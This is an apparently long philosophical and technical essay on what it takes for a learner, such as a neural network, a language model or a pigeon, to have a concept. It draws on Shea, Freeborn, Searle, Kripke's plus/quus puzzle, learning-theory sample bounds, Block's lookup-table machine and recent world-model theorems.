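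Shea calls a step like this content-general. A step from one representation to another is content-general if its reliability depends at most on the meaning of broadly logical terms, such as "all", "and" and "if". It is content-specific if its reliability also depends on what the non-logical representations are about. When someone sees a certain arrangement of fur, ears and whiskers and thinks "That's a cat", the step is content-specific. It is usually right, but only because that arrangement usually belongs to a cat.

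*Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (Shea, 2021) treats this as a contrast between two kinds of program. Training gives a basic neural network many separate input-output dispositions, such as producing "train" for some pictures and "cherry" for others. The correct output for a picture of a train gives no information about the correct output for a picture of a cherry. Because the same connections store all the dispositions, teaching the network a new one can erase the old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

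Some game-playing programs get round this by keeping a separate record of every situation they have met and the rewards that followed. When a new screen appears, the program finds the most similar screens in its records and averages their rewards, giving more weight to closer matches. The calculation is the same whatever the screens show. Shea argues that this part of the program does not depend on particular contents, whereas the trained dispositions do.

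A bare mapping fails this standard because it consists only of content-specific steps from input to output and gives the learner nothing to reason with. But people rely on content-specific steps too, so using them does not show that a learner lacks concepts. Shea contrasts two ways of learning an invented category. Some people learn the rule that anything with long legs and no spots is a "flug" and apply it deliberately. Others learn to recognise a "dax" from many features at once, which requires feedback.

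Experiments suggest that these are different processes. Doing a second task at the same time interferes with the rule but has little effect on the many-featured category. Moving the response key makes the many-featured category harder to learn. People who sort by many features may, like the network, be unable to say accurately which features they used. Unlike the basic network, they can reason with the result, "It's a dax", as they do with anything else they believe. Shea thinks concepts are useful because the same representation takes part in both kinds of step.

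A difference in how two learners are built usually leads to a difference in behaviour sooner or later, when they meet a combination or a question that their training didn't cover. This is the best reply to the objection that the build shouldn't matter if two learners behave identically, since we agree that a friend has the concept of a sparrow without looking inside her head. If their behaviour never differed, it would be hard to say why the reusable item mattered so much.

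Neural networks may still have such items. Shea says the distinction is a matter of degree. He cites evidence that some components of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do fairly general jobs, such as attending to the object of a sentence or tracking which words refer to the same thing.

### A model of the target

A learner could have a reusable item for planets and still know very little about how they move. Freeborn's standard is about how well the learner represents the target itself. On his account, a learner understands a property of a target insofar as it meets four conditions:

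1. Part of the learner functions as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
2. The model systematically tracks the property without memorising it.
3. There are bridge principles, meaning stable links between the elements of the model and those of the target.
4. The learner can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

EQUATION meets all four for the distance a body falls in the first second or two. Its formula is the model, the bridge principles link t to seconds on a clock and d to metres, and it derives the distance by multiplying. A model can be adequate without being perfect. In one of Freeborn's examples, a student uses the equation dN/dt = −λN to predict how many nuclei in a radioactive sample have yet to decay, where N is the number remaining and λ is a constant. The equation describes a smooth decline, while the nuclei decay one at a time and at random,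 but the prediction is good enough for a large sample.

LOOK-UP fails the second condition. Freeborn explains memorising in terms of compression. A rule H captures a pattern in some data D only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D),

where L(H) is the length of the rule in bits, L(D | H) is the number of bits needed to correct the rule's errors, and L(D) is the length of a plain list of the data. Suppose each distance takes 10 bits to store, the formula takes 100 bits to write down, and each of its answers needs a 3-bit correction. For 10 distances, the list takes 100 bits and the formula with its corrections takes 130, so the formula saves nothing. For 100 distances, the list takes 1,000 bits and the formula only 400.

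Freeborn also proposes a stability test. A learner that isn't memorising should give roughly the same answer when we change something irrelevant, such as the background of a photograph. He presents this as a necessary condition, and LOOK-UP shows why it isn't sufficient. LOOK-UP receives only the time, so changing the colour of the skydiver's suit wouldn't affect its answers. Compression is the more useful test for a learner with such a narrow input.

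Compression isn't sufficient either, because a shortcut can compress the data. If most of the cats in the training photographs were lying on sofas, "sofa" would be a short and fairly accurate rule for "cat". Freeborn excludes such rules because they depend on the sample rather than on anything stable about cats.

The argument for this standard is that it separates a learner that predicts well for a reason from one that has been lucky or has stored the answers. It also allows for degrees of understanding. Freeborn credits the astronomer Tycho Brahe with a little understanding for predicting where Mars would be in the near future by filling the gaps between his observations, and credits Kepler with more for deriving the positions from an ellipse.

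Whether a bare mapping amounts to having a concept depends on what produces it. A table doesn't have the concept, but the cat-flap program may, because Freeborn is willing to say, loosely, that a network's learned function is its model of what makes something a cat. He also counts the camera, the steps that turn a picture into numbers and the rule for reading the output as part of the learner, as long as they are fixed in advance and run automatically. A probe that a researcher later trains to read some quantity off the network's internal activity may provide evidence about the model, but it doesn't add to what the program itself can derive.

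A learner could meet Freeborn's four conditions without being able to reason about cats at all, which may seem wrong. Freeborn would probably accept this result, since he calls his account "thin" and doesn't claim that it captures the ordinary idea of understanding. The conditions also leave out causes. For example, a learner could predict storms from a barometer without representing that moving the needle by hand won't cause a storm. The conditions are best used to judge how well a learner grasps a particular property, which is a separate question from whether it has a concept that it can think with.

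### Contact with the world

Some philosophers would add a requirement to any of these standards. In 1980, John Searle imagined an English speaker in a room who uses a rule book to choose which Chinese symbols to send out in response to the symbols that come in. People outside the room think the answers come from a Chinese speaker. Searle argued that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and that a computer running a program is in the same position.

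A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Freeborn's account allows for this, because it requires only a suitable model somewhere inside the learner, wherever the learner's boundaries lie. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what any of the symbols meant. People who accept the first reply usually aren't persuaded by this, since they can say that the man now has a second system running inside him that understands Chinese, even though he doesn't.

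The man seems to lack any connection between the symbol for "cat" and cats. Philosophers call this connection grounding. Language models such as GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI system that took in and produced only text, were obviously open to the same doubt. Freeborn divides the doubt into two questions that people often treat as one: whether such a model understands the language, and whether understanding the language gives it any understanding of the world the language is about.

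One argument is that what a system represents depends on what the system is for. GPT-3 learned to predict the next word, so it needed information about words. It answered 64.3% of the questions on a trivia test correctly without seeing any examples first, but it could have done so by registering which sentences are common. A medical chatbot is meant to find out what is wrong with someone's skin, and it fails if its diagnosis is wrong. There is therefore a stronger case that it represents skin, even if it too processes only text. The weak point in this argument is that the best way to predict text about rashes may be to keep track of facts about rashes.

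If Burge and Hilary Putnam are right, even a text-only chatbot could share our concepts. Their view, called social externalism, is that what a person's concept refers to depends partly on how other people use the word. The patient with the pain in his thigh is thinking about arthritis because he uses the doctors' word and would accept their correction. Most of us can think about the Higgs boson in this way while knowing almost nothing about it. A chatbot that adjusts its use of "tattoo" when a user corrects it seems to meet the same condition.

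The chatbot has never had a headache, so the gap in its knowledge is larger than any patient's. But Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, wrote books in English, and it would be strange to say that she didn't understand the word "red".

The leading models now take images as well as text, and many of them can act by running code or using websites. Developers also train them on whether the code works or the task gets done, so predicting the next word is no longer their only function. Both changes weaken the case for saying that such models have no contact with the things their words refer to. They wouldn't have persuaded Searle, who considered a robot with a camera and said that the man in the room would just receive more symbols. Grounding also can't replace the other standards, because the cat-flap program has a camera pointed at real cats and still can't draw a conclusion about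 them.

A stricter form of the requirement, in keeping with Dretske's emphasis on learning, concerns the learner's history. Suppose a computer fault happened to produce an exact copy of the cat-flap program without any training. The copy would work the locks equally well, but on this view its label would mean nothing. Some philosophers accept that result. For a judge, the stricter requirement matters mainly because it makes the training record part of the evidence.

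### Conscious grasp

The philosopher David Bourget argues that grasping a thought is a matter of conscious experience. Someone who has never seen colours may believe that ripe tomatoes are red, because others have told her, without fully grasping what she believes. Bourget concludes that experience explains this difference between believing and grasping better than the inferences she can make do.

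This is persuasive for colours and pains. It is less clear what experience adds to the concept of a prime number or a contract. The philosopher Derek Ball argues from social externalism that no concept, not even *red*, requires a particular experience. If the English word "red" expresses the concept, a person who has only read about colours can acquire it from the word. Bourget could agree that this person has the concept but say that they don't grasp it.

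Experience isn't enough for having a concept if the argument about the parrot is sound. The parrot presumably sees red, but according to Brandom in *Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, a genuine observer differs from it in sapience, the capacity to understand, rather than sentience, the capacity to feel. For Sellars's purposes, it makes no essential difference to knowledge whether something that merely responds to red is an animal or a machine.

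If having a concept required consciousness, a judge would also be unable to decide whether a program has one, because there is no agreed test for whether a program is conscious. Shea uses conscious deliberation to pick out concepts, but his account does not depend on the deliberation being conscious. He describes the thinking by what its representations do. That seems sensible here too. A judge can decide whether a program meets one of the other standards and leave open whether it is conscious.

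### One standard or several

The standards call for different evidence, so choosing one also decides which tests are worth running.

| Standard | What the learner needs | Does a bare mapping pass? | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Correct sorting and responses | Yes, if it extends to new cases | Compare outputs with the target's on new cases, including some where likely shortcuts fail |
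| Inferential role | Knowledge of what follows from the category and what it rules out | No | Ask new questions about the same target, from a list written in advance |
| Recombination | The capacity to put familiar elements together in new ways | No | Try combinations that were missing from training, with and without the object present |
| Representation | One internal item, used again each time | No | Look for the item inside the learner, change it and see whether every use of it changes |
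| Model of the target | Freeborn's four conditions | A table fails; a network may pass | Change irrelevant details; compare the size of the model with the amount of data |
| Grounding | A suitable connection to the things themselves | Depends on its inputs and history | Examine the inputs, the training record and how the learner responds to correction |
| Conscious grasp | Experience of what the thought is about | Unknown | No agreed test |

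Pluralists think there is no need to choose a single standard. People ask about concepts for different reasons, and someone who wants a cat flap to open for cats doesn't need a program that can reason about them. Brandom's own view allows several grades of concept. He argues that labelling, describing and two more sophisticated abilities form a series in which each presupposes the ones before it. The third is the ability to use a claim without asserting it, as when someone says "If that is a cat, the flap should open" without calling anything a cat. A judge could report how far along the series a learner gets without using the word "concept".

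The seven standards can't all be placed in a single order, however. The cat-flap program has a connection to cats but makes no inferences about them, while a text-only chatbot may be able to make the inferences without the connection. People who meet one standard usually meet the others, which may be why one word has served for all of them. A pluralist would say that because programs now meet some standards without meeting others, we need to specify which one we mean.

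Those who want a single standard can reply that pluralism makes it too easy to avoid a disagreement. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode could each claim to be right in a different sense of "concept", without having to say why a concept is worth having. If concepts are worth having because they let us reason about things that aren't in front of us, then a learner that can't do this lacks what matters, even if it has a concept in some other sense.

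The more practical worry is that people will credit a program with a concept by one standard, then rely on it as if it met another. Brandom warned against this when he offered to let labels count as concepts. The company with the skin program could say, correctly by the ability standard, that its program has the concept of eczema. A school might then trust the program to advise on whether a child with eczema should stay at home, which depends on what follows from having eczema. Pluralism is safe only if people always state which standard they are using. "It labels photographs of eczema as dermatologists do" is a smaller claim than "It has the concept of eczema", but no school would take it to mean that the program knows whether eczema is contagious.

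## What matching the target's outputs can prove

The eczema program has matched dermatologists on the photographs checked so far. A school that wants to rely on it cares about other photographs, and about questions that no photograph can answer. Learning theory can quantify part of what a match proves about unchecked cases, though philosophers had earlier questioned whether it proves anything about them.

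### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagines someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. When someone asks her for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", where

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

If so, she should have answered 5. Every sum she has done fits both rules, so we can't tell from her record which one she was following.

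Nobody believes that she meant quus, but it is hard to say which fact about her makes the claim false. She might say she learned to add by counting two heaps of marbles together, but the sceptic can suggest that by "count" she meant something that also departs from ordinary counting at 57. Testing her on 68 + 57 would rule out this version of quus and leave the versions that first depart from addition at 69 or at a million.

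The puzzle also applies to programs, with training examples in place of past sums. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) use it in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* to argue that a good score on new cases doesn't prove that a model has learned a rule, because the new cases only make a finite list longer. Achille and Soatto (2022) give an example outside arithmetic in *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*. A set of photographs labelled "kitchen" could also illustrate "indoors", "furniture" or "white stuff".

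### Dispositions, mistakes and simplicity

A natural reply is that she was disposed to answer 125 all along. A sugar lump is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, and she would likewise have said 125 if anyone had asked her last week. With a program, we can often check this by running last week's copy.

Kripke has two main objections. One is that her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. Her dispositions therefore fit plus, but they also fit a version of quus that differs from plus only for such numbers. We could reply that she would give the right sum if she had a larger brain and a longer life. Kripke answers that nobody knows what she would do with such a brain. We can't stipulate that she would go on as she had meant to, because what she meant is in dispute.

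The other objection is about mistakes. Suppose she tends to forget to carry, and answers 115 to "68 + 57". If she means whatever function fits her answers, then she means a function other than addition, one that gives 115 for these numbers, and she has made no mistake. To call the answer a mistake, we must already know which function she meant. Her disposition determines only what she will say, whereas what she means by "plus" is supposed to determine what she ought to say.

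In practice, the pattern of a learner's errors can help distinguish slips from a change of rule. A learner that follows one procedure and occasionally slips should get steadily worse as the sums get longer. If it handles each digit correctly 99% of the time, it will get about 82% of 20-digit sums right and 61% of 50-digit sums. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fits a single error formula to the addition scores of three language models. The formula works for two of them and fails completely for Gemini Pro, possibly because that model uses different algorithms for sums of different lengths. When the prompt made all three models follow one digit-by-digit procedure, without mentioning addition, Gemini Pro's errors fitted the formula too. This is decent evidence, but it wouldn't persuade Kripke's sceptic, who can describe any pattern of slips as the correct performance of some other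 function.

Another reply is that plus is simpler than quus. Kripke thinks this misunderstands the problem. Simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses about some fact, but the sceptic claims there is no fact here to have hypotheses about. Someone who knew everything about the woman would not need simplicity, and still could not say what makes plus the right interpretation.

The appeal to simplicity is stronger when the learner is a program, because simplicity can then serve as a guide, though a fallible one, to code and internal activity that a judge may not have seen. Even inspecting the code and activity doesn't quite end the argument. A machine's gears can slip or melt, and Kripke points out that whether we call the result a malfunction depends on what the designer meant the machine to compute.

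In his own solution, Kripke gives up the search for a fact about the individual speaker. Her answer is correct because other people who add would not correct it. Barman and colleagues note that this helps a speaker more than a model, because other speakers can go on correcting her, while the model is tested against a fixed record of past judgements.

Even without a solution, Kripke's puzzle shows that when we conclude from matching outputs that a learner has the rule for addition, we also assume something about which rules that kind of learner is likely to follow. People who have learned to add up to 56 practically never follow quus, but we know much less about which rules networks follow.

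### Networks that learn a quus

In a feed-forward network, signals pass from input to output once, without loops. Achille and Soatto show that such networks, including the usual image classifiers, can't capture the concept of an even number, no matter how large they are or how much data they train on.

The reason is easiest to see in a network that receives the number as a single quantity and uses the most common type of unit. The graph of its output is a chain of finitely many straight segments. After the last bend, the graph can switch between "even" and "odd" at most once more, so the network gives the same answer for every number beyond some point. Even if it is right about every number up to a million, it is certain to be wrong about infinitely many larger ones.

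In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, He and Wu (2026) trained networks to add binary numbers. Networks trained on sums of up to ten symbols learned a rule that agreed with addition on the sums they were trained on but differed from it on longer ones. He and Wu call this rule a quus. Training on sums of up to twenty symbols almost eliminated the quus, and those networks added at least 99.2% of pairs of hundred-bit numbers exactly.

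He and Wu also prove that finite experience can sometimes determine a rule for inputs of every length. Their example is reversing a string of symbols. One learner stores each symbol by its position, so training on strings of up to 40 symbols doesn't determine what it should do at position 41. Another stacks the symbols like plates, adding each one to the top as it hears it and then taking them off from the top. It never uses the height of the pile, so it meets the same eight situations in strings of any length, and it has met all eight by the time it has seen strings of two symbols.

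Suppose everything the second kind of learner responds to comes from a fixed, finite list. Then, according to the theorem, there is some length such that any learner of this kind that is right on all inputs up to that length is right on every input its memory can hold. In experiments by He and Wu, networks trained on strings of at most five symbols reversed a string of a million symbols without error once they were given a larger memory.

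He and Wu offer this as an answer to Kripke's claim that no finite disposition settles plus against quus. It answers the objection about finitude for learners of the right kind. But a learner's correct answers so far don't reveal how it works, including whether it uses positions. He and Wu have a check for this that needs only short inputs. They shift all the position numbers by the same amount, and if the answers change, the learner was using those numbers.

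Lewis, Ghani and colleagues (2025), in *Filter Equivariant Functions*, reach a similar result by pure mathematics. Suppose we know that a function turns the list [2, 3] into [3, 2]. It might reverse every list, or it might leave lists of three items alone. Now suppose that it ignores what the items are, and that removing items before applying it gives the same result as removing them afterwards. To find what it does to [2, 4, 3], we can remove one item at a time:

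- without the 4, the list is [2, 3], so 3 must come before 2;
- without the 3, it is [2, 4], so 4 must come before 2;
- without the 2, it is [4, 3], so 3 must come before 4.

The only possible output is [3, 4, 2]. One example of length two fixes the function for every list. Lewis and colleagues don't claim to have answered the sceptic, who could ask why we should assume the function behaves this way when we remove items.

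Right answers can also come from the wrong procedure. Barman and colleagues gave language models an explicit rule for adding digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. One model, Qwen3-32B, got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those answers also had correct steps. At 35 digits, its score fell to 39. Stronger models are now available, so these scores don't establish a limit on what programs can do. But a judge who saw only the answers would have had no sign that the steps were often wrong.

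### Knowing when a learner has arrived

A learner can reach the right rule without anyone being able to tell that it has. Achille and Soatto say that a learner understands a concept if, after finitely many observations, it settles permanently on a correct program for the concept. In 1967, the computer scientist E. Mark Gold described a method that achieves this. The learner goes through a list of possible rules in a fixed order and always adopts the first that fits everything it has seen.

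Suppose Kripke's quus comes before plus on the list. The learner will keep quus until it sees a sum that contradicts it, such as 68 + 57 = 125, and then move on. Plus has a fixed place on the list, say 400th, so at most 399 wrong rules come before it. If the learner keeps receiving sums until it has seen a counterexample to each of them, it will reach plus and stay there.

But no observer can tell when this has happened. A learner that has given correct sums for a year could be at rule 400, or it could be at rule 380, which gives wrong answers for a number nobody has tried. Achille and Soatto conclude that in general we have to keep checking. Learning theory gets a more useful result by requiring only a high probability that the rule is nearly always right.

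### How many examples are enough

The guarantee for the medium-build learner was of this kind. When there are finitely many possible rules, a standard result says that the following number of examples is enough:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

- m is the number of examples, each an input with its correct output.
- H is the set of rules that the learner can choose from, and |H| is the number of rules in it.
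- ε (epsilon) is the error we will tolerate, meaning the probability that the learner's rule gives the wrong output for a new case.
- δ (delta) is the probability we will tolerate that the examples turn out to be so unrepresentative that the error exceeds ε.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The result assumes that the correct rule is in H, that the learner picks a rule that fits all its examples, and that examples and new cases come independently from the same source.

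In the proof, a rule is bad if its error is more than ε. The chance that a bad rule fits one random example is less than 1 − ε, so the chance that it fits all m of them is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is below |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the formula.

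Suppose a learner has to sort animals into cats and others by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the animal has fur, has whiskers or barks. We want an error of at most 5%, with 95% confidence, so ε and δ are both 0.05. If we know that the correct rule is a conjunction, such as "has fur and has whiskers and does not bark", there are three options for each feature: the rule requires it, forbids it or ignores it. That makes 3^10 = 59,049 possible rules, and

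m ≥ 20 × (10.99 + 3.00) ≈ 280.

If the rule could be any function at all, the numbers are very different. Ten yes-or-no features give 2^10 = 1,024 possible animals, and a function can say yes or no to each of them independently, so there are 2^1024 functions. Then

m ≥ 20 × (709.78 + 3.00) ≈ 14,256.

Yet only 1,024 inputs exist. The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, which in this case is more than the learner needs. If every animal is equally likely, about 3,068 random examples will cover 95% of them. But the learner would then be right because it had seen nearly every animal. For any animal it hasn't seen, half of the functions that fit its examples classify the animal as a cat and half don't, so the examples give no evidence either way.

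To generalise, a learner must restrict the rules it will consider, or at least prefer some to others. Computer scientists call this its inductive bias, and it can't come from the examples themselves. The same problem arises in Kripke's puzzle, where someone who could follow either plus or any version of quus would learn nothing about large sums from small ones.

For neural networks, counting the possible rules explains very little. A network with a million adjustable 32-bit numbers could represent up to 2^32,000,000 rules, for which the formula gives about 444 million examples. Many networks generalise from far fewer. Freeborn describes experiments from 2017 in which networks memorised random labels perfectly, yet networks of the same design generalised well when the labels were real. Training must somehow favour some rules over others. Researchers only partly understand this bias, which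 limits what we can infer about a network from its matching outputs alone.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A judge can avoid the problem of counting rules by testing a finished learner on fresh cases. There is then only one rule to consider, so |H| is 1 and ln|H| is 0. If the learner gets 60 out of 60 random cases right, we can be 95% confident that its error is at most 5%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 2,996 random cases without a mistake. These limits hold for any learner, even one that uses a lookup table, and they are the most secure thing that matching outputs can prove.

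It is also limited to cases from the same source as the test. If we draw all our test sums from numbers below 57, quus makes no errors, so by the learning theorist's definition, a learner that computes quus has learned addition perfectly. If one sum in a hundred includes a number of 57 or more, quus is still wrong at most 1% of the time, well within the 5% error we allowed.

The guarantee is also about average error, which doesn't show where the errors fall. An error of 3% could mean that the eczema program misses a few cases of every sort, or that it nearly always fails on the skin colour that appears in 3% of the photographs.

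A bias towards simple rules doesn't protect the learner from this, because a shortcut such as detecting sofas instead of cats is a simple rule too. If the shortcut works for nearly all indoor photographs, it satisfies the guarantee for them but still rejects cats photographed in the street. A judge who is worried about street photographs has to test the rule on them, because a larger sample of indoor photographs won't help.

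### A perfect match from a table

In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that suggests these doubts would remain even if the learner matched the target on every possible input.

Block imagines a machine that takes an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to work out from typed conversation whether the other party is a person. The machine's programmers have written down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything the two have typed so far and sends the next line, so it always has a sensible answer. Block says that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

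If that is right, correct outputs alone can't make a learner intelligent, because how it produces them also matters. The same seems true of having a concept. The machine could chat about cats for an hour, and even answer questions about what follows from being a cat, by looking up lines that people had written. It would pass the inferential tests as well as the sorting ones, provided somebody had foreseen the questions.

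The usual reply is that nobody could build the machine. If the judge can choose from 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, there are 10^81 possible conversations after 27 turns, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block accepts this but thinks it doesn't matter. He is arguing against the claim that intelligence consists in a capacity to give sensible replies, and a merely conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what something consists in.

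The mere possibility of a lookup table that passes a conversation test doesn't refute the claim that passing is evidence of intelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber has argued that, because a table for a long conversation can't fit into the universe, a machine that passes a long enough test must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Passing would then be good evidence of intelligence even if it isn't what intelligence consists in. This seems the right response for anyone judging real programs, just as a thermometer reading is useful evidence of temperature even though we can imagine a thermometer with 39 painted on it.

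A perfect score is stronger evidence against a lookup table when the target has more possible inputs. The cat-flap program takes in 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of entries in a complete table would be more than 362,000 digits long. That table is too large to store. A complete table for the animals with ten features has only 1,024 entries and would fit on a few sheets of paper, so a perfect score there doesn't rule out a table. Even with a large target, a learner could store the common cases and guess the rest, and it would do well on any test that sampled common cases.

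### Compression

A learner that can't store every answer has to store something shorter. Under Freeborn's test, a rule counts as compression only if it and its corrections together take fewer bits than a list of the answers. A lookup table is that list, so it saves no bits.

There are 57 × 57 = 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56. Each sum takes 7 bits to store, so the list of all the sums takes 22,743 bits. Suppose a program for adding takes 500 bits. It makes no errors, so no corrections need to be stored with it, and the data is reduced to about 2% of its original length.

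Compression also explains the earlier difference in the number of examples. Sixteen bits are enough to specify one of the 59,049 conjunctions, whereas an arbitrary function of ten features takes 1,024 bits. The term ln|H| measures this length in different units. A learner limited to rules with short descriptions needs only a modest number of examples to pick out a good one. Freeborn, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, counts a pattern as real if a description of it compresses the data and predicts better than chance.

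Even so, compression isn't enough for a concept, because it hardly distinguishes plus from quus. If the clause about 57 adds 30 bits to the program, quus takes 530 bits and still compresses the list to about 2% of its length. The program for plus is 30 bits shorter, which is a reason to prefer plus, but only in a programming language where adding is easy to express. In a language with a built-in command for quus, the program for quus would be shorter. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point in the 1950s about the word "grue", which applies to green things examined before some date and to blue things not examined before it. Green looks simpler than grue to us partly because we already have a word for it.

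More importantly, a compressed mapping is still a mapping. A mechanical adding machine with seven wheels can add any two numbers of up to six digits. It compresses a trillion pairs into a few teeth and levers that carry the ones. But it can't infer that the order of the numbers makes no difference, or that someone who paid 57 from a purse of 125 has 68 left. EQUATION had the same limitation. A learner that compresses well avoids one way of lacking a concept, but it may not meet several of the other standards.

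### Behaviour that requires a model

Conversely, some theorems show that if a learner performs well, it must contain something like a model of the target.

The best-known result is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models*, it proves only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its surroundings as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. People often cite it for the much stronger claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Conant and Ashby interpret the fixed pattern of responses as a model, but the pattern can be to do the same thing every time. For example, if closing the blinds gives a room the same light whatever the weather, a perfect regulator of the light just keeps them closed, and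 it would be absurd to call that regulator a model of the weather.

Richens and colleagues prove something stronger about agents that can pursue many goals. Suppose a delivery robot works in an office building, and each time it presses the lift button there is a 70% chance that the lift comes within a minute. Nobody has asked the robot for this figure, but we can recover it from the robot's choices by offering it an either-or goal:

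- turn left first, then press the button 50 times and get the lift at most k times; or
- turn right first, then press it 50 times and get the lift more than k times.

The first turn matters only because it shows which option the robot has chosen. If k is 20, a competent robot turns right, because it will almost certainly get the lift more than 20 times. If k is 45, it turns left. As we raise k, the robot switches from right to left at around 35, which puts the chance of getting the lift at about 35/50, or 70%. We can repeat this for every action in every situation to build a table of the likely outcomes. That table is a predictive model of the building, and we got it from the robot's behaviour alone.

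The error in each recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where P is the true probability and n is the number of subgoals in the longest chain that the robot can handle. Here δ is the robot's failure rate compared with the best possible robot, so δ = 0.1 means that it succeeds at least 90% as often. Fifty presses make a chain of about 101 subgoals, because the robot has to get back to the button each time and then obtain a particular result. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07. With a chain of 1,001 subgoals, it is at most 0.02.

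The bound is much weaker for rare events. If the lift had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going to the wrong floor, then even with a chain of 101 subgoals, the bound would allow an error nearly five times as large as that probability. The robot could be very capable without registering that this ever happens.

The proof assumes that there are finitely many situations and that the robot can get from any one to any other. It also assumes that the probabilities never change, that the robot sees everything that matters, and that it doesn't choose at random. Finally, the robot must do fairly well on every goal up to the given length, which is unrealistic. Richens and colleagues therefore tested agents that did well on average but failed completely at some goals, in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. The researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as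 the agents learned to handle longer chains.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may choose at random, as long as δ is below one half, and it may see only part of its situation or none of it. For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes also finds a more efficient set of goals, each offering a choice between only two chains. The error bound then shrinks roughly as (log n)/n instead of 1/√n. When the longest chain grows from 100 subgoals to 10,000, the original bound falls to a tenth of its value and the new one to about a fiftieth.

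### Why a recoverable model may not be a concept

These results prove more than a high test score does, because they rule out the possibility that the agent succeeded without information about how its world works. But they don't apply to most of the learners this question is usually about. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only immediate results, its choices put no useful limit on any of the probabilities. Such an agent needs to know only which action is more likely to work, not how likely either one is. A program that labels one photograph at a time isn't choosing between actions, so the theorem doesn't show that it has a model of cats, however accurate its labels are.

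Where the theorem applies, it holds for any agent that behaves in the right way, however the agent works inside. That includes an agent that is just an enormous table listing the best action for every goal and history. We could question this table as we questioned the robot and recover an accurate model of the building. But the probabilities are in the table only in the sense that someone who asked enough questions could work them out. Similarly, the four numbers in the medium-build learner implied things about gaining weight that the program couldn't infer. Freeborn requires the learner itself to derive predictions from its model. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that agents use the model to plan, or anything about what agents know.

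The gap is clearer when the robot's situation is hidden from it. Suppose the robot has no working sensors, so the whole building seems the same to it. Cifuentes shows that a nearly optimal robot's choices would still reveal the probabilities. The robot can do well by deciding which option is more likely, making its first turn accordingly and then wandering at random, since it has unlimited time. It may achieve its goal without ever registering that it has. If we describe the goals in terms of what the robot can observe, the result no longer holds, and an optimal robot needn't contain any information about the building.

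A predictive model can also leave out causes, as with the learner that predicts storms from a barometer. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can pursue goals perfectly in one environment without information about which of two simultaneous events causes the other, and would need that information only if the environment changed.

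## Testing on new cases and new combinations

Few learners can pursue the range of goals these theorems require. If a learner only labels things or answers questions, a judge has to choose test cases where someone with the concept would answer differently from a learner that relies on a shortcut or memory.

Suppose most of the cats in the cat-flap program's training photographs were lying on sofas. The program might have learned to recognise cats or to detect sofas, or it might only have stored the photographs.

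| Test photograph | Recognises cats | Detects sofas | Stores photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on a sofa, from training | Cat | Cat | Cat |
| Cat on a sofa, new | Cat | Cat | Guesses |
| Cat in a street, new | Cat | Not a cat | Guesses |
| Empty sofa, new | Not a cat | Cat | Guesses |

A new photograph of a cat on a sofa can expose a program that relies on stored photographs, but not one that detects sofas. To expose the sofa detector, the judge has to show it a cat without a sofa, since the sofa shouldn't matter, or a sofa without a cat. A program with stored photographs could also do better than guessing by finding the one most like the new picture, so the new pictures should look quite different from the old ones. If the program passes, the judge can test it on new combinations of things it has already been shown.

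### Pigeons that look for people

In 1964, the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported that pigeons could learn to pick out photographs with people in them. Herrnstein points out in *Biology Can Use Trained Animals* that no finite list of visual features defines how a person looks in a photograph. In each session, a pigeon saw about 40 pictures that contained a person or part of one and about 40 that didn't, in random order. If the picture contained a person, pecking a key sometimes produced food. Otherwise, pecking produced no food and kept the picture on the screen longer.

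Within a few weeks, the pigeons pecked quickly when a picture contained a person and slowly or not at all when it didn't. They did this even with pictures they had never seen, and Herrnstein says they were about as accurate as people.

He gives no percentages, but a follow-up does. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, trained eleven pigeons to respond to pictures of trees, water or one particular woman. The pictures without trees included a stick of celery and a vine climbing a wall. In ten test sessions, every picture was new. The researchers counted only the pecks made before any food arrived, so the birds couldn't use the food to work out which kind of picture they were seeing.

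They then compared every picture containing the target with every picture without it, and calculated how often the pigeons pecked faster at the one with the target. Random pecking would average 50%. The pigeons averaged 85% for trees, and 79% for both water and the woman. They did no worse than in training sessions that mixed old and new pictures, so they can't have relied only on remembering individual pictures.

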